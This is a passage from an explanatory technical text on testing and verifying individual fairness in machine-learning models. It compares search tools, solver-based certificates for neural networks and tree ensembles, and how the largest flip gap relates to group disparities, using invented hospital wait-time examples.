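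The local phase then looks for more instances around each one found. To keep the two decisions the same, the tool mostly changes fields with small gradients. EIDIG works the same way as ADF but reduces computation by reusing gradients from earlier steps. It found 19% more instances than the best earlier method, with a reported speedup of 121%. In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) ran ADF for 15 minutes on a census-income network with sex as the sensitive attribute. ADF found about 18,200 instances, compared with 10,400 for Aequitas.

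ExpGA (2022) again needs only black-box access. It chooses promising starting inputs with an explanation method, which estimates how much each field contributed to a prediction, and then generates new inputs from them with a genetic algorithm. This makes it the method most similar to the genetic search for D, but it too aims for a long list of discriminatory inputs. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025), ExpGA generated 10,000 different inputs for a census-income network, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and 26.7% were discriminatory. ADF, which uses the network's gradients, reached 27.2%.

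Wang and colleagues' MAFT keeps EIDIG's two phases but estimates the gradients from outputs alone. For field i, the estimate is

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where x + h·eᵢ is the same input with field i raised by h. If one more hour of work a week raises the predicted probability of a high income from 0.40 to 0.43, the estimate for that field is 0.03. An input with n fields needs n + 1 predictions, which the model can make in one or two batches. The tool does need to see the probability, because the final yes or no would usually stay the same after such a small change.

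On 14 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, MAFT found 5.6% more instances than EIDIG and 7.9% more than ADF, though neither difference was statistically significant. It was 16% slower than EIDIG. White-box access therefore seems to matter little for neural networks if the tester can see the scores. The hospital forests might be harder to search this way, because their outputs change in steps, so the estimated gradient would often be zero.

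### Scoring an input by how many outcomes it can have

Monjezi and colleagues criticise the earlier tools for searching on "binarized feedback", in which an input either discriminates or doesn't. This describes Aequitas well, but it describes the gradient tools less well. They use the size of the output difference while searching, although they stop as soon as the decision changes.

Their own white-box tool, DICE, tries all m combinations of the sensitive attributes on one person and sorts the m outputs into groups, so that outputs in the same group differ by no more than a small tolerance. If there are k groups, the person's score is log₂ k bits, which the researchers call the min-entropy version of quantitative individual discrimination, or QID. A second version, based on Shannon entropy, also takes the sizes of the groups into account. If group i contains nᵢ of the m outputs, the score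 is

log₂ m − Σ (nᵢ/m) log₂ nᵢ.

They illustrate the two scores with four people and 16 combinations of sex, race and age.

| Person | Sizes of the groups | Min-entropy score | Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | sixteen groups of 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.3 | 1.875 |

An ordinary flip test can only distinguish the first person from the others. The two entropy scores agree on the extremes but rank the last two people differently. Monjezi and colleagues prefer the min-entropy score because they consider the fourth person's pattern more complex and serious.

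DICE searches for the person who maximises

k + (1 − e^(−0.1δ)),

where δ is the largest distance between groups. The second term is always below 1, so distance only breaks ties between people with the same number of groups. With the tolerance of 0.025 that the researchers used, a person whose outputs are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56 has three groups and outranks a person whose outputs are 0.05 and 0.95. The second person's flip gap is 15 times as large. DICE thus looks for a worst case, but not the same one as a search for D. The two come close when the sensitive attribute has only two values. No person can then have more than two groups, and the tie-break decides which one wins.

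The researchers tested ten networks. On the census data, which has 90 combinations of sex, race and age, DICE started from people with about 14 groups of outputs and within an hour found people with about 36. It generated about 230,000 inputs, and on average only six of them had the highest score, so a developer has a short list to examine first. DICE also found more instances than competing searches. In the 15-minute runs with sex as the sensitive attribute, it found 79,000, over four times as many as ADF.

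HyFair, the tool in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), first uses a solver to look for any pair with different outcomes, then searches randomly around that pair for the largest number of groups, k.

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026), a newer tool, combines an average and a maximum in one score. It is a code editor extension that trains a small neural network on a developer's dataset and tests that network for bias. Its overall fairness score runs from 0 to 100, with points deducted for the mean QID, the maximum QID and three other measures. A low score could therefore come from a mild dependence on the sensitive attributes across everyone or an extreme dependence for one person, and the developer has to look at the separate figures to know which. The published results for three datasets list the means but not the maxima.

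FairLint-DL also defines QID differently from DICE. It averages the model's predicted probabilities over all versions of a person, then takes the entropy of that average. If a model ignores gender and gives someone a 50% chance of a high income, the average is 50% and its entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible score, even though the flip gap is zero. By the published formula, any average between about 1.3% and 98.7% exceeds the tool's threshold of 0.1 bits, so the tool counts the case as discriminatory.

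This probably explains a strange result for the German Credit dataset. All 200 people tested counted as cases of discrimination, with a mean score of 0.935 bits. Yet for the typical person, the lowest probability across the versions was about 94% of the highest. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari interpret this as a disagreement between individual and group fairness. A simpler reading is that the network was unsure about most applicants. Its accuracy on this dataset was only 68.5%.

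### Using causal links to choose what to change

All these tools have to select which of the other fields to vary. Du and Chen argue that some fields matter much more than others because they interact with the sensitive attribute. In the census data, for instance, age affects marital status, and the two together affect the income prediction.

CausalFT is a framework that can work on top of an existing tool. It builds a causal graph from the training data to find the field that the sensitive attribute influences most, and treats that field as sensitive too during the search. For example, if the sensitive attribute is age and it most influences marital status, the two members of a starting pair may differ in both, and the tool varies only the other fields. After the search, CausalFT pairs each generated input with a record from the test data that differs from it only in age, and discards inputs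 that have no such record. The final instances therefore meet the usual definition.

Du and Chen combined CausalFT with six tools and tested it on four types of model and eight datasets, using three measures of fairness. CausalFT improved the result in 93% of the 1,296 comparisons, though the size of the improvement varied a good deal. The table shows the percentage of generated inputs that were discriminatory on the census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The first two columns of figures are for a neural network with five hidden layers.

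| Tool | Access | Network | Network, with CausalFT | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronFair | white-box | 32.5% | 36.1% | 17.9% |
| EIDIG | white-box | 30.8% | 30.1% | 16.7% |
| ADF | white-box | 27.2% | 28.4% | 15.5% |
| ExpGA | black-box | 26.7% | 24.9% | 15.3% |
| BREAM | black-box | 25.0% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Symbolic generation | black-box | 22.6% | 24.8% | 13.9% |

CausalFT improved four of the six tools by one to four percentage points and made EIDIG and ExpGA slightly worse. Two of the three fairness measures in the 1,296 comparisons are group disparities, which Du and Chen computed on the generated inputs. A larger disparity counts as a better result for the tool, but the generated inputs are not a sample of any real population, so these disparities don't measure how the model treats real groups.

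The random-forest column should also be read with some care, because the researchers adapted the white-box tools for forests to use a measure of each field's importance. On forests, the white-box tools' lead over the black-box tools mostly disappeared.

### Why the counts are not comparable

How many discriminatory instances one tool finds relative to another depends heavily on how the experiment limits each search. In 15-minute runs by Monjezi and colleagues, ADF found 75% more instances than Aequitas on the census data. Wang and colleagues instead gave each tool a fixed number of starting points and attempts. Their average figures imply that ADF found roughly 13 times as many instances as Aequitas, but that Aequitas found instances more than twice as fast. The two experiments also used different datasets and settings, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from limiting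 time rather than attempts.

The ranking changes again when tools are limited by the number of inputs they generate, because being slow then doesn't count against a tool. Symbolic generation does reasonably well in the table above, where every tool generated 10,000 inputs, but it did far worse in the hospital experiment, which limited time instead.

The starting points also affect how many discriminatory instances a search finds. Ma and colleagues changed only the starting inputs of four existing tools. They trained a second model on data in which they had altered everyone's sensitive attributes, and chose as starting points people on whom this model and the original disagreed. The average number of discriminatory instances found rose from 1,803 to 3,038. If a comparison gives one tool better starting points, readers could easily mistake their effect for that of a better search method.

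The threshold can change a count just as much. In the invented wait-time model, 222 inputs have a gap above 10 minutes and 104 have a gap above 20. For classifiers, the count can also depend on how many values the sensitive attribute can take, since testing a person under nine age groups gives the decision more chances to change than testing them under two sexes.

A local search often returns to an input it has already tried, and Wang and colleagues attribute Aequitas's low totals to its getting stuck in repeated paths. Du and Chen count only distinct inputs. They also count both members of a flip pair as discriminatory instances, whereas Wang and colleagues' published procedure adds one member at a time. Near-duplicates are harder to deal with, because a thousand variations on one applicant, each with a slightly different income, are all distinct inputs but may reflect a single quirk of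 the model.

Reporting the largest gap avoids some of these problems. The gap is measured in the output's units, such as minutes, and duplicates can't inflate it. Results from two searches of the same model over the same test domain can be compared directly, even if the searches had different budgets.

### Asking a solver for a single pair

Concolic testing tries to find out whether any discriminatory pair exists, rather than to list many pairs or find the largest gap. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the method runs the model on an actual input while recording each step as a formula. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) applies it to networks whose neurons output zero when their input is negative and pass it on when it is positive. Each of these neurons therefore has two branches. The tool records which branch the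 input took at each neuron, then uses a solver to search for a new input that takes the other branch at one of them. This lets it systematically explore parts of the network that random inputs may never reach.

The basic version, PyCT, starts from one person and changes only the sensitive attribute. PyFair extends this with a double network, two copies of the model that receive the same ordinary fields but can receive different sensitive ones. The double network outputs 1 if the copies reach different decisions and 0 if they agree, so any input that produces a 1 gives a discriminatory pair. The solver can change the ordinary fields and the sensitive attributes at the same time. Both versions need the network's weights.

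PyCT found a discriminatory pair in 23 of 25 benchmark networks. Fairify, an earlier solver-based tool, found one in 19. However, Fairify was limited to 30 minutes per network, and PyCT took longer than that on two of the five networks where only PyCT succeeded.

PyCT found a discriminatory pair in each of four networks trained on bank-marketing data, although Huang and colleagues had estimated the share of discriminatory inputs at 0% for all four. They made each estimate by drawing 100 people at random, 100 times over, and changing their age. In the hardest case, PyCT took ten hours to find a pair. Discriminatory pairs can also remain after retraining. For one census network, retraining with instances from ADF cut the estimated share of discriminatory inputs from 9.33% to 2.61%, and retraining with instances from EIDIG cut it to about 1%, but PyFair still found a pair in each retrained network.

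Finding no pair is less conclusive than finding one. PyCT spent more than 14 hours on one German Credit network without finding a pair, but Fairify found one in the same network. The number of possible paths grows so quickly with the number of neurons that PyCT usually runs out of time before checking them all. Huang and colleagues show that if it does check them all, finding no pair proves that none exists. The same approach could in principle apply to gaps. A tester could use the solver to search for a pair of patients whose predicted waits differ by more than 30 minutes, and a proof that no such pair exists would make 30 minutes a certified upper bound on D.

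## Can the true largest gap be computed or bounded?

The largest gap that a search has found, L, is a lower bound on D. A certified upper bound, U, needs an argument that covers every input in the test domain, including the ones nobody has tried. A program that looks for such a proof is called a verifier. Together, the two bounds give

L ≤ D ≤ U.

When the upper bound on D equals the largest gap found, we know D exactly. In the invented wait-time model, the formula hq/10 rules out any gap above 46 minutes, and the input (23, 20) has a gap of 46 minutes, so D is 46.

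An upper bound can be too loose to be useful. The hospital forests predict by averaging past waits of at most 360 minutes, so no gap can exceed 360 minutes. For Indigenous status at hospital H7, the genetic search found a gap of 48.85 minutes, so the true largest gap, D, is between 48.85 and 360 minutes.

Using a solver to check whether any pair has a gap above 200 minutes would narrow this range, because either L would rise above 200 or U would fall to 200. Nine such checks, each with a threshold near the middle of the remaining range, would determine D to within a minute, but it is hard to get the solver to complete them.

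### An exact answer for two trees

Decision trees are the easiest case because they sort all possible inputs into a limited number of groups. Suppose a model predicts patients' waits by adding the outputs of several trees, and only two of them use the sensitive attribute s, which can be 0 or 1. Tree 1 adds 10 minutes if s = 1 and the patient is under 30. Tree 2 adds 15 minutes if s = 1 and at least 20 people are waiting.

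Changing a patient's age from 41 to 67 makes no difference to the gap, because both ages are on the same side of 30. Four cells therefore cover every possible patient.

| Flip gap in minutes | Fewer than 20 waiting | 20 or more waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10 | 25 |
| 30 or over | 0 | 15 |

D is exactly 25 minutes, and checking four cells is enough to prove it.

We could also have added up the largest gap from each tree, 10 + 15 = 25. That sum is always an upper bound, but it can be too high because the trees' conditions may conflict. If tree 2 instead added its 15 minutes for patients aged 50 or over, the sum would still be 25. But no patient is both under 30 and 50 or over, so D would be only 15.

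For a single tree, a computer can find D by comparing every pair of leaves and checking whether one patient could reach both by changing only s. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs. An ensemble is much harder because the same patient has to fit the chosen leaves in all the trees. Checking every cell isn't practical, because 18 ordinary fields with nine thresholds each produce 10¹⁸ cells.

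### Why large ensembles are hard

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) includes, among the questions a verifier should answer, whether two people who differ only in a protected attribute, or a proxy for one, can get different predictions. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this question is NP-hard, even with a single sensitive field and trees that apply at most three tests. A fast method that always worked would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

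Their proof starts from one of those problems, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a set of yes/no variables and a list of clauses such as "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃", and the task is to find out whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Ahmad and colleagues convert any such puzzle into an ensemble:

1. Each clause becomes a tree. With n trees in total, a tree outputs 1/n if its clause is true and −1 if it is false.
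2. One extra tree has a clause that is true only when s = 1.
3. The model's decision is "yes" if the outputs add up to zero or more.

If every clause is true, the sum is 1. If any clause is false, the sum is at most −1 + (n − 1)/n, which is below zero. When s = 0, the extra clause is false, so the decision is always "no". When s = 1, the decision is "yes" only for inputs that solve the puzzle. A flip pair with different decisions therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

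In this construction, changing s shifts the score by the same amount for every input, so the proof covers changed decisions but doesn't directly cover the size of a gap. A small alteration extends it to gap size. Each clause's tree now adds one minute if s = 1 and the clause is true, and nothing otherwise, much like the two trees above. The largest gap is then the largest number of clauses that can be true together, which equals the total number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Computing D for a waiting-time ensemble is therefore NP-hard too.

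Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, extended the hardness result to trees that split only once. This version applies only to decisions, not to scores. If each tree uses one field, changing s moves everyone's score by the same amount, so D for the score is easy to compute. It is still hard to find out whether the other fields can bring somebody's score close enough to the threshold for that shift to change the decision.

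### Turning trees into constraints

Because the problem is NP-hard, no known method can handle every ensemble, but many practical ones are manageable. The usual approach is to translate the trees into a form that a general-purpose solver accepts. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) represents each threshold in the ensemble, such as "age is under 30", with a yes/no variable. Extra rules exclude impossible combinations, such as being under 30 but not under 50. The solver then searches for two inputs that agree on every ordinary field but whose outputs differ by more than a chosen amount G. The paper uses this search to measure how much of the input space is affected, but a single such pair is enough to prove that D is above G.

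For the two trees above, let a = 1 if the patient is under 30 and b = 1 if at least 20 people are waiting. The gap is then 10a + 15b. A pseudo-Boolean solver handles such weighted sums of yes/no variables. If we search for a gap above 20, the solver returns a = b = 1, and if we then search for one above 25, it proves that none exists.

Ahmad and colleagues use pseudo-Boolean constraints to look for pairs in which one member's probability is at least 0.5 + p and the other's is at most 0.5 − p. On their benchmarks, this was about ten times as fast as earlier tools. With p = 0.3, finding a pair proves that D is at least 0.6, because one probability is at least 0.8 and the other is at most 0.2. But finding no pair doesn't prove that D is below 0.6, because a person could score 0.99 with one value of s and 0.35 with the other.

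Varshney and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer linear program, in which the solver maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers usually use branch and bound, which produces upper bounds on the maximum as it runs.

Suppose that three trees each add 10 minutes when s = 1, one for patients who arrive in the morning, one for the afternoon and one for the night. The gap is 10m + 10a + 10n, where m, a and n are each 1 if the patient arrives at that time and 0 otherwise, and no two of them can both be 1. The solver first allows fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier. The largest gap is then 15 minutes, with all three variables at one half. The real maximum can't be higher, because the easier problem allows every solution the real one does. The solver then branches on m. If m = 1, the other two must be 0 and the gap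 is 10. If m = 0, the other two add up to at most 1, so the gap is at most 10. The upper bound is now 10, and a patient who arrives in the morning reaches it, so D is 10. If we had stopped the solver before it branched, 15 would still have been a valid upper bound.

Varshney and colleagues report that their method scales to ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. It also handles models with more than two classes, which earlier methods of this kind could not.

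### Bounding a neural network

A neural network has no convenient cells to check. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, state the problem as finding

δ_max = max |f(x′) − f(x″)|, over all pairs with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε,

where d is a fairness distance between two people and ε is the largest distance at which they still count as similar. One of their distances is

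d(x′, x″) = (Σ θᵢ |x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where θᵢ is the weight on field i and p sets how the differences combine. Sensitive fields get a weight of zero, so changing them adds nothing to the distance. If all the other weights are positive and ε is zero, two people count as similar only when every ordinary field matches. These are exactly the flip pairs, and δ_max is D. A larger ε also admits pairs whose ordinary fields differ slightly. This can only raise the maximum, so any upper bound for a larger ε is an upper bound on D as well.

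Each neuron computes a weighted sum and passes it through an activation function. The sum is linear, but the activation is often a curve, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which a mixed-integer linear program can't represent. Benussi and colleagues enclose the curve between straight segments. Where the curve bends downwards, as the sigmoid does for positive z, a line joining two points on it lies below the curve and a tangent lies above. Where it bends upwards, the tangent lies below and the joining line above.

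For example, the line from z = 0 to z = 2 gives 0.690 at z = 1, where the sigmoid is 0.731. Splitting the interval in two cuts the largest error from about 0.04 to about 0.01. With the 32 grid points that Benussi and colleagues used, the error was around 0.00001. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, consists of two straight pieces, so it needs no approximation. However, a classifier usually ends with a sigmoid to produce a probability, so some approximation remains.

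The solver uses two copies of the network and chooses both people. Because the segments allow everything the real network can do and slightly more, the maximum of the approximated problem, δ*, is at least δ_max. Branch and bound gives an upper bound on δ* at every step, and this is also an upper bound on D when the distance ignores the sensitive fields. The tester can therefore stop at any time and keep a valid certificate.

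The solver also returns a lower bound on δ*, but this may exceed D because it may come from outputs that only the approximation allows, or from a pair whose ordinary fields differ. To get a lower bound on D, the tester has to run a flip pair through the actual network.

Benussi and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons on four datasets covering income, payment defaults, credit risk and violent crime. They stopped the solver after 180 seconds. In a further test on the crime data, they certified networks with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons each. They still got non-trivial bounds within three minutes, but the bounds grew with network size, most likely because the solver had less time to tighten them. In the worst case, the time needed to find the exact maximum grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

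None of these certificates measures a flip gap. Benussi and colleagues removed the sensitive fields before training, so changing only gender or race could not affect the output, and D was zero. The bounds were above zero because ε, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.25, let the ordinary fields differ. At ε = 0.25, every network had a bound above 0.5. A gap that large between two people would mean different decisions, but an upper bound alone doesn't prove that such a pair exists.

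The same program can help train a fairer network. For each training example, the solver finds the similar person whose output differs most, and the training penalises that difference. On the income data, this gave a network with 100 neurons a certified bound of 0.0007, compared with 0.042 for the best earlier training method. The network took nine hours to train.

### Proving that no decision changes

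*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) presents a verifier for networks with ReLU neurons. The verifier checks whether any flip pair gets two different decisions, which is simpler than finding the largest gap. Each neuron has two possible branches, so a solver may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons. When Biswas and Rajan gave 25 networks directly to a standard solver, it settled only one within 30 hours.

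Fairify makes the problem smaller before it calls the solver:

1. It splits the test domain into boxes. One box for the census data contains people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week.
2. For each box, it computes the highest and lowest value that every neuron can receive. Suppose a neuron computes hours worked minus age. In this box the result is at most 60 − 80 = −20, so the neuron always outputs zero and Fairify can remove it without changing any prediction.
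3. It uses the solver to look for other neurons that can never become active in the box, and removes those too.
4. It gives the solver 100 seconds to find a pair with different decisions in the smaller network, or to prove that there is none.
5. If time runs out, it also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated inputs and looked unimportant, then tries again.

The fifth step is risky because a neuron that was inactive 1,000 times may still become active for some other input. A proof that relies on this step applies only to the pruned network, and Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer deploy that network instead of the original.

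A discriminatory pair in any one box shows that the whole network is unfair, but proving the network fair requires a proof for every box. With an hour per network and smaller boxes, Fairify found a discriminatory pair in three networks beyond the 19 it had settled in 30 minutes. It did not prove any network fair over the whole domain.

The results vary more for individual boxes. These are six of the networks after 30 minutes. Eleven of the verdicts relied on the fifth step.

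| Network (sensitive attribute) | Neurons | Boxes in the domain | Boxes proved fair | Boxes with a discriminatory pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit 3 (sex) | 23 | 201 | 6 | 195 |
| German Credit 4 (sex) | 24 | 201 | 199 | 2 |
| Bank Marketing 6 (age) | 35 | 510 | 354 | 156 |
| Bank Marketing 3 (age) | 117 | 510 | 108 | 27 |
| Census 3 (race) | 71 | 16,000 | 1 | 16 |
| Census 4 (race) | 221 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 |

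The gap for a yes/no decision is never above 1, so finding a single discriminatory pair proves that D is exactly 1. In this sense, Fairify computed D exactly for 22 networks. But D is 1 for both German Credit 3, which has discriminatory pairs in nearly every box, and German Credit 4, which has them in only two. It also doesn't show how far the underlying score moved.

### Repairing a network with a guarantee

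Verification can also guide changes to a model. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool that starts from 100 training examples and considers every version of each person that differs only in the sensitive attributes. ProF computes ranges that contain the network's internal values for all these versions, and adjusts the earlier layers to narrow them. It then uses a mixed-integer program to search for the smallest change to the last layer that puts all versions of the same person on the same side of the decision threshold.

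Bounding each neuron separately can give ranges that are much too wide. In an example from the ProF paper, one neuron receives x₁ + 6x₂ and another receives x₁ − 6x₂, where x₁ is between 0 and 8 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. Each value can reach 14, but they always add up to 2x₁, which is at most 16. A method that treats the neurons separately allows for a total of 28. Its lower bound on the network's output is −1.8, while the true minimum is −0.6. ProF therefore tracks how the neurons depend on the inputs, which lets it repair the network with smaller changes.

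Ma, Xuan and colleagues tested nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Before the repair, an average of 9.2% of the 100 examples had versions that received different decisions, and afterwards none did. Across the full datasets, the share of discriminatory inputs fell from 10.6% to 0.4%. The average repair took 18 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

The guarantee covers only the 100 examples and their alternative versions. In five of the nine cases, the full dataset still contained discriminatory inputs after the repair, so D for the decision was still 1. In the other four, the researchers found none in the dataset or in 100,000 random inputs, but this doesn't prove that none exist.

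### The price of a certificate

All these verifiers need white-box access to the trees' thresholds and leaf values, or to the network's weights. An auditor with only black-box access can't rule out a larger gap at an input they haven't tried, unless they know something else about the model, such as the 360-minute limit on the hospital predictions. Someone with the hospital model files, which Perera and colleagues had, could translate the 12 forests into constraints and try to compute D, or at least bring its upper bound well below 360 minutes.

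Size is the other practical limit, and it depends on the input domain as well as the number of neurons or trees. Fairify decided every box for German Credit 4, a small network with 24 neurons, but under 1% of the boxes for Census 8, which has only 10 neurons, because the census domain has far more boxes.

A certificate also applies to the whole test domain, including impossible people. A low upper bound is therefore reassuring, because if no pair in a wide domain has a gap above five minutes, no real patient in that domain does either. But a high value may come from an unrealistic input, even when it is exact. In one of Fairify's boxes, the discriminatory pair was an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week, entered with two different races. Testers can add constraints to exclude such cases, but the bound then covers only the inputs that remain. Fairify accepts limits on any field, and Varshney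 and colleagues keep their pairs close to the dataset.

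## Why can the largest gap misrepresent how groups are treated overall?

Even an exact value of D describes only one flip pair. It doesn't depend on how many patients resemble that pair, or on which group gets the longer wait. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, raise this objection to the measure Perera and colleagues proposed, arguing that rare extreme cases easily dominate it. They conclude that it can't reliably reflect group disparities, meaning differences between groups in average outcomes, errors or predictions across a real population.

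### Three models and three rankings

Suppose that three emergency departments each see 100,000 patients a year, half of them women, and each uses a different model.

- Model A adds 45 minutes to a woman's predicted wait in one rare situation, which 1 in 10,000 patients of either gender meets.
- Model B adds two minutes for every woman.
- Model C has no gender field. It adds ten minutes for anyone who lives in a certain area, which is home to 70% of the women and 20% of the men.

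Apart from these additions, women and men get the same predictions on average.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, in minutes | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Average flip gap (woman minus man) | 0.0045 | 2 | 0 |
| Group disparity (women's mean minus men's) | 0.0045 | 2 | 5 |
| Women per year who get a longer prediction | 5 | 50,000 | 35,000 |

The disparity for Model C is 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 5 minutes. Model A is worst and Model C is best by D. Group disparity gives exactly the reverse order. By the average flip gap, Model B is worst, and Model A is almost as good as Model C.

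Model A has a D of 45 and adds 225 minutes a year to women's predictions in total, while Model B has a D of only 2 and adds 100,000. D would still be 45 if Model A penalised men instead of women. D can also increase without any change for real patients. If Model B added another 45 minutes for women with a combination of fields that no patient ever has, its D would rise to 47. The 48.85-minute gap that the genetic search found at hospital H7 could come from a model like A, or from one that gives thousands of people a much longer wait.

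### Splitting a group disparity in two

Model C can have a D of zero and a disparity of five minutes because a group disparity has two parts, and D limits only one of them. Let S be the patient's recorded gender, 1 for women and 0 for men, and let X be all the other fields. The disparity is

E[f(X, 1) | S = 1] − E[f(X, 0) | S = 0],

where E is an average and the bar means "among". Now subtract and add E[f(X, 0) | S = 1], which is the average prediction the female patients would get if a clerk entered them all as men. The disparity becomes

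E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) | S = 1] + (E[f(X, 0) | S = 1] − E[f(X, 0) | S = 0]).

The first term is the flip part, the average signed flip gap among women. The term in parentheses, the composition part, compares women with men when the gender field is set to "male" for everyone, so it reflects only differences in their other characteristics, such as where they live.

Every signed flip gap in the test domain lies between −D and D, so their average does too. If the domain includes all the real patients, the flip part can't exceed D in size. But D doesn't limit the composition part. If Model C added 60 minutes instead of ten, the disparity would be 30 minutes and D would still be zero. A high D also doesn't show that either part is large.

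The two parts can also cancel. Suppose the developers of Model C notice the five-minute disparity and subtract five minutes from every woman's prediction. The averages now match, but D has gone from zero to five because the model predicts five minutes less for a woman than for a man from the same street. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves a related conflict under two assumptions, one of which is that the predictions don't already satisfy statistical parity. The most accurate predictor that does satisfy parity can't also meet Dwork and colleagues' condition for treating similar people similarly, however loosely one scales that condition. Similar offsetting appears in real data. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) describes loan data with almost no overall difference in acceptance between two groups,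 but it estimates a direct effect of group membership of 3% and a negative effect of about 1.7% from other factors associated with membership.

Economists have long used the same split to study wage gaps. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, credit it to Kitagawa in 1955 and to Oaxaca and Blinder in 1973. They warn against two popular methods for breaking the parts down by feature. Both methods can wrongly attribute a difference in outcomes to the relationship between features and outcome, even when that relationship is identical in the two populations and only their composition differs.

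The split also depends on which group we start from. Suppose a model adds ten minutes only for women who live in the area from the example above. Women get seven extra minutes on average, and men get none. If we re-enter the women as men, the flip part is 7 and the composition part is 0. If we re-enter the men as women instead, only the 20% who live in the area are affected, so the flip part is 2 and the composition part is 5. Both versions are correct, and in each the flip part is no larger than D, which is 10.

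Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, checked whether the choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of an intensive-care dataset. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one of the two parts of the gap in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. Only two of the 27 reversals and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level, so most could be noise. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher. Differences in condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference group, but −0.7 points with men. The researchers recommend reporting both versions, which is easy for an auditor who can query the model.

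Dwork and colleagues prove a more general limit for yes/no decisions. Their condition is that two people's chances of approval can differ by no more than the distance between them. Suppose that this distance is 0.4 between anyone in the area and anyone outside it, and zero between people on the same side of its boundary. To make the women's distribution of addresses match the men's, we would have to move half of the women out of the area, which is an average move of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 across all the women. The smallest average move that makes the distributions match is called the Earthmover distance. They show that the two groups' approval rates can differ by up to this amount, here 20 percentage points, without any pair of people violating the condition. A lender reaches the limit by approving 40% of applicants from the area and nobody else. Treating similar people similarly therefore guarantees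 similar approval rates only if the groups themselves are similar.

### An average over pairs with similar outcomes

Perera and colleagues contrast D with an earlier measure for regression models. They describe it as the average difference between predictions for two similar inputs with different sensitive attributes, which sounds like an average flip gap. The original definition is different. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, pair every person in one group with every person in the other and compute

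(1/(n₁n₂)) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, y is a person's true outcome and ŷ the prediction. The weight d is larger when the true outcomes are closer. For numerical outcomes, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the researchers used e^(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). Two patients who actually waited equally long get a weight of 1, and two whose waits were two standard deviations apart get 0.018. "Similar" therefore refers to what happened to the two people. Their ages, triage categories and arrival times can all differ.

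This is the individual version of the measure. The group version averages the weighted differences first and then squares the result, so positive and negative differences can cancel. An example with four invented patients shows the effect.

| Patient | True outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Woman 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Man 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man 2 | 2 | 2 |

The model predicts the men perfectly and gives both women the same middling value. The first woman's prediction is 1 too high and the second's is 1 too low, each compared with the man who had the same outcome. The individual version is 0.51 and the group version is zero. If d is 1 for every pair, the group version is the squared difference between the two groups' mean predictions.

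Berk and colleagues use these quantities as penalties during training. In one of their two settings, the model doesn't receive the sensitive attribute, so D is zero, but the penalty can still be positive. Conversely, a flip pair that resembles nobody in the dataset adds nothing to the penalty, however large its gap. Perera and colleagues are right that averaging over pairs smooths out extreme cases, although squaring restores some of their weight. The average squared flip gap is 4 for Model B and about 0.2 for Model A, a ratio of 20 to 1. For the plain averages, the ratio is 444 to 1.

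### Testing for group differences in errors and predictions

A group disparity measured on a sample may be due to chance, so several researchers have developed statistical tests for regression models. Gursoy and Kakadiaris test for error parity, which requires prediction errors to have the same distribution in every group. They first apply the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions and is fairly sensitive to differences in the tails. If this test shows a difference, they shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance produces equally large differences in the errors' mean, variance, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails).

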